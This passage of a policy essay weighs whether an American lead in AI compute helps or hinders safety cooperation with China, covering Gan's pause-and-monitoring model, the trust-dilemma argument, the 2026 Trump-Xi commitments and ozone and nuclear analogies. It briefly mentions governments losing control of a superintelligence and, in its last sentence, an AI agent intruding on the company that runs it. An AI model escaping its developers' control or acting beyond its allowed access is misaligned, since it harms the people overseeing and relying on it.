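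The risk also depends on whether the rival can tell where the leader means to stop. Qian asked people in Washington who favoured tighter controls how large a lead over China would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian concluded from their policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Beijing can presumably draw the same conclusion, and a government that expects the pressure to grow without limit has more reason to act early.

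## What does cooperation add, and does a lead help to get it?

A country with a large compute lead can make its own models safer on its own, but it can't be sure that a rival has stopped developing dangerous systems unless the rival lets it check. In Gan's model, that assurance matters because a joint pause can last longer than the 12 months that a leader has alone. If the first country to complete the takeoff period ends the danger for everyone, extending a joint pause from 12 months to 24 cuts the risk of catastrophe from 27 per cent to 7 per cent, and a 36-month pause cuts it to 2.3 per cent.

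Other governments can also warn the leading country about accidents. Chinese companies don't have to disclose serious incidents to the public, so the US government might learn of a dangerous accident at a Chinese laboratory only if the Chinese government told it. Foreign governments also have legal powers that the leading country lacks, such as ordering a local company to disconnect a server or hand over its records.

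Independent testing is harder for the leader to provide because its rival has little reason to trust the results. The American body that tests Chinese models belongs to the Commerce Department, and Washington would presumably be just as wary of Chinese tests of American models. Testers from a third country, such as those at the UK AI Security Institute, might convince both governments.

### Which safety research can rivals share?

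Some kinds of cooperation could help a rival more than they improve safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four dangers of joint research: it might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets or give the rival a chance for sabotage. The paper concludes that research on verification and shared protocols is less risky than work on infrastructure or evaluations.

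Verification means checking claims about an AI system or the chips behind it, such as how much compute a training run used. Confirming a developer's claims usually doesn't improve its model. The main danger is that inspectors might learn about a data centre's hardware or security. A rival could also hide a flaw in a jointly built tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. Each side would have more reason to trust a tool it had helped to build.

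The Open Skies Treaty shows how countries can limit what inspectors learn. Its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, using certified sensors with a fixed resolution. The country being observed can inspect the aircraft first or supply its own.

Protocols are written procedures, such as those for reporting accidents or deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They mostly record what both sides already know, so countries can agree on them without revealing secrets. However, governments and companies may push for standards that favour their own industry.

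Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety research could also train dangerous models. Evaluations are risky when they involve methods for getting the best performance out of a model, since a rival could use those methods to improve its own. Testing a model's ability to attack computer networks may also reveal sensitive information about those networks. Tests for false or biased answers raise fewer of these problems.

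This ranking covers only the risks of cooperation, so an area that is safe to work on together may not be the most useful one. The leader can also share a safety technology without any agreement. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had locks too.

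### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

Whether rivals can agree to stop depends on what each expects to gain by continuing alone. One argument for racing is that the United States must build superintelligence before China because it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give this advantage, but claims that this makes racing self-defeating for three reasons. A rival that expected to become defenceless might attack before the project was finished. If the developers lost control of a system able to defeat any army, their own country would be in danger too. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own democracy.

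In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does too. The table compares their illustrative payoffs with the ones Gan uses.

| A country's choice | Its payoff if the rival holds back | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
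| Hold back (Katzke and Futerman) | 10 | 0 |
| Race (Katzke and Futerman) | 2 | 1 |
| Hold back (Gan) | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Race (Gan) | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will hold back too. Under Gan's payoffs, it should always race unless something deters it.

The two papers differ mainly on how attractive it is to race alone. In Gan's example, a country that races alone faces a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If that risk were above 34 per cent and nothing else changed, racing alone would be worse than joint restraint, and Gan's prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. Much therefore depends on how dangerous governments believe the technology is, and accidents and safety research could change that belief.

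Even in a trust dilemma, a government may race out of fear. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it would race unless an agreement brought the second figure below 10 per cent.

David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's AI adviser, objects that the United States cannot verify whether China keeps its promises. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy, so inspectors could check for one without learning much else. They are much less hopeful about arms control for AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are hard to separate.

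They are probably too optimistic about superintelligence as well. Companies develop more capable models on the same chips they use for ordinary products, often in the same data centres. Inspectors in China also wouldn't know how many chips to look for, because of smuggling.

A workable agreement would therefore need much more than promises. Gan describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China declare their compute, inspectors count the chips and all training takes place in audited data centres. Sacks's objection is weaker against such a system, but neither government has publicly accepted one.

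### How long could an agreement last?

Gan's agreement game models when two countries would pay for enough monitoring to keep a joint pause going. With the payoffs in the table, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0, so each gains 1.5 by cooperating. A country that secretly continues its research gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and resumes its own research.

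Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of timely detection, q, is high enough that

3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q ≤ 2.5

This requires q to be at least 32 per cent. The agreement can hold if achieving that chance costs each country no more than the 1.5 it gains.

The later in the pause a secret programme starts, the less time monitors have to find it. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a later programme has more compute and reaches the leader's level sooner, even though the gap between the countries' models hasn't changed.

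| Month of the pause | Months the leader has to respond | Longest average wait for detection that still deters cheating | Gain from cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 months | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months | −0.30 |

In this example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. A leader that needs two months to resume research after discovering a violation can rely on the agreement only until month 10.9. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and checking that they do, makes cooperation more valuable and extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

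A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but about two out of three attempts would still go undetected. A government that insisted on a 90 per cent chance would need six times as much monitoring at the start. In Gan's example, that monitoring would cost more than three times what either country gains from cooperating. An agreement that removes the incentive to cheat might therefore still fail to satisfy someone as sceptical as Sacks.

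Evenly matched rivals need more monitoring. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up so quickly that deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's standard cost, the two countries could not reach an agreement. This is a point in favour of a lead, which gives the leader more time to discover cheating and respond.

But the follower in Gan's main example is much weaker at research than China probably is. If the follower were as strong as Parrack's national compute ratio implies, the agreement would last between 2.5 and 8 months. With his ratio between laboratories, it would last at most 2.5 months. Under the national ratio, halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to at least a year, so better verification could make up for a smaller lead.

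A lead can also make an agreement harder to sustain. Gan normally assumes that each country would win half of the control at stake in a race. If the leader would instead win 55 per cent, the agreement lasts until month 10.8, and at 60 per cent only until month 2.9. The follower gains less from an agreement that preserves its smaller share, so it has more reason to cheat.

The months depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration, and on each country being willing to resume racing if the other cheats. If a race carries the 80 per cent risk in Gan's main scenario, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than restart it. The threat to resume racing becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Governments would need some other reason to comply during the first six months.

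### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI for several years, but their commitments remain limited. According to Bucknall and colleagues, AI first became a topic at a summit between the two countries' leaders in 2023. Officials held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

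Trump and Xi went further when they met in Washington in September 2026. A White House fact sheet announced a communication channel for serious incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

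In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that their interests would not always coincide.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on rented chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. American officials made more specific claims afterwards. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed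 to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military action on its own. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included this.

On 20 November Trump said he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that this was a change for Trump, who had said regulation would help China, but that he gave no details or timetable.

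| Commitment | Where it appears | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, September | What the dialogue can decide |
| Channel for serious incidents | White House fact sheet, September | What counts as an incident |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's prepared speech, 10 November | Whether China has accepted the same terms |
| Greater cooperation on AI | Chinese written account, 19 November | What the cooperation will involve |
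| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's television interview | Which decisions it covers |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's press conference, 20 November | Almost everything |

Beijing's stated position is broader than Bessent's account. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control. Human control could include military decisions, but Xi did not mention them in the published summary. China's foreign and commerce ministries also opposed the new chip rule.

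The incident channel is probably the most useful of these measures in the short run. Its main gap is the lack of a common definition of an AI incident, which should be one of the easier gaps to fill because Bucknall and colleagues consider such a definition suitable for cooperation. Exchanging testing practices is more sensitive. Officials could safely compare when companies test and who checks the results, but they would have to be more careful about methods that draw out a model's most dangerous abilities.

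The announced terms could help with accidents, but none of them limits training or allows inspections, so they don't yet provide the assurance that a joint pause would need.

### Does a lead bring a rival to the table?

Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large capability advantage. It says such a lead would increase American influence over AI safety in China and help democracies get favourable terms. Gan's model partly supports this view, because in it a leader with more time to respond can accept an agreement with less monitoring.

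Paul Triolo takes nearly the opposite view in The Cairo Review. He says American attempts to hold China back have blocked an international safety regime and will keep doing so, because no global rules can work without China. He also says that American blacklists made it harder for leading Chinese AI organisations to attend international conferences, and that no leading Chinese AI company took part in the 2025 meeting on safety research in Singapore. He suggests relaxing some chip controls, such as those on hardware used to run models, to build trust.

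The talks of 2026 don't fit either view completely. Since Triolo wrote in mid-2025, the two governments have agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel while the export controls have continued. Beijing promised more cooperation three days after the new chip rule in November. Restrictions evidently don't rule out talks, though they may help explain why the results are modest.

But the talks began without the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants, and the September agreement followed a summer of accidents at American companies. Fear of similar accidents may have done as much as the existing American lead to bring the two sides together. A larger lead might get more cooperation from China, but nothing so far shows that it would.

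The chip controls may give Washington more direct bargaining power, since it could offer to relax them in return for inspections. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". But Washington would give up part of its lead by relaxing its controls, and Anthropic wants to lengthen that lead.

China may also refuse cooperation that would make a temporary disadvantage permanent. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Trump repeated his claim that whoever wins in AI wins at the same press conference where he promised guardrails. A joint pause would keep China in second place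 for as long as it lasted. The same article gives a nuclear example, calling three-way arms negotiations unfair and unrealistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

A lead therefore seems to help more with enforcing an agreement than with getting the follower to accept one. An incident channel requires little of the follower, so the United States may not need a longer lead to improve it. For a joint pause, which requires much more, the leader would probably have to offer something in return, such as chips, safety methods or a share of the benefits.

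### Ozone and the value of acting together

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated what the country would gain by cutting ozone-damaging chemicals on its own. Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century.

| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
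| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| American cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | 10.3% | 49% |
| Cuts under the Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The United States had good reason to protect the ozone layer alone, because its benefits would be about 65 times its costs. But joint action would give it more than two and a half times the benefit at the same cost. The effect of acting alone would also be temporary. American cuts would make a clear difference by 2050 but almost none by 2100, since other countries would go on releasing the chemicals. The effect of a unilateral AI pause could be temporary too if followers later built the same dangerous systems.

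Cooperation on AI is harder than cooperation on ozone was. Cutting the chemicals cost little, and a country that kept using them gained no military advantage over one that stopped. A long AI pause could cost far more than $21 billion. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join. The United States could use access to chips in a similar way, but only with countries that couldn't make or smuggle in enough chips themselves.

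Protecting the ozone layer depends on the sum of countries' efforts, while preventing an AI catastrophe depends more on the country that does the least. Cooperation is therefore more valuable for AI, but one country that refused to take part could also do much more damage.

### The nuclear monopoly and Castle Bravo

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, a much larger lead than it has in AI. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere and inspect for violations. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted those bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan.

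The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American programme. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on their first limits on long-range missiles until 1972, when their forces were much closer in size and satellites let each side count the other's launchers.

This is evidence against the idea that a large lead naturally produces cooperation. The Soviet Union had little reason to accept rules that would stop its programme while the United States still had the bomb. The later agreement fits Gan's model better than it may seem, because more equal rivals need better monitoring, which satellites provided cheaply.

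But one case from the start of the Cold War can't show how China would respond to an American lead in AI. China already has advanced models, so it would not be accepting a rival's monopoly. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would also have a reason to stop developing it. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had that reason in 1946, because nuclear weapons don't act on their own.

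A country that is ahead can also misjudge its own technology and harm people abroad, as the United States did with its Castle Bravo test. On 1 March 1954 it exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because the designers had misunderstood how part of the fuel would react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5. All 23 of the boat's crew developed radiation sickness, and one died later that year. The United States paid Japan $2 million in 1955.

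The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union at the time, but this did nothing to protect the fishermen. As with the AI accidents of 2026, the leader could have prevented much of the harm by itself, here by using a smaller bomb or a larger exclusion zone. Japanese doctors had to treat the crew, and Japanese scientists analysed the ash to find out what had made the crew ill.

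Public alarm about fallout helped lead to the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China did not join, and they kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. An agreement among the leading powers therefore removed much of the danger without including every country that tested nuclear weapons.

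Countries could not monitor an AI agreement the way they monitored that treaty. Instruments far from an atmospheric test can detect the explosion and its fallout, so governments could check compliance without entering one another's territory. A secret training run leaves no such trace, and even a company can go weeks without noticing an intrusion by an AI agent it runs.
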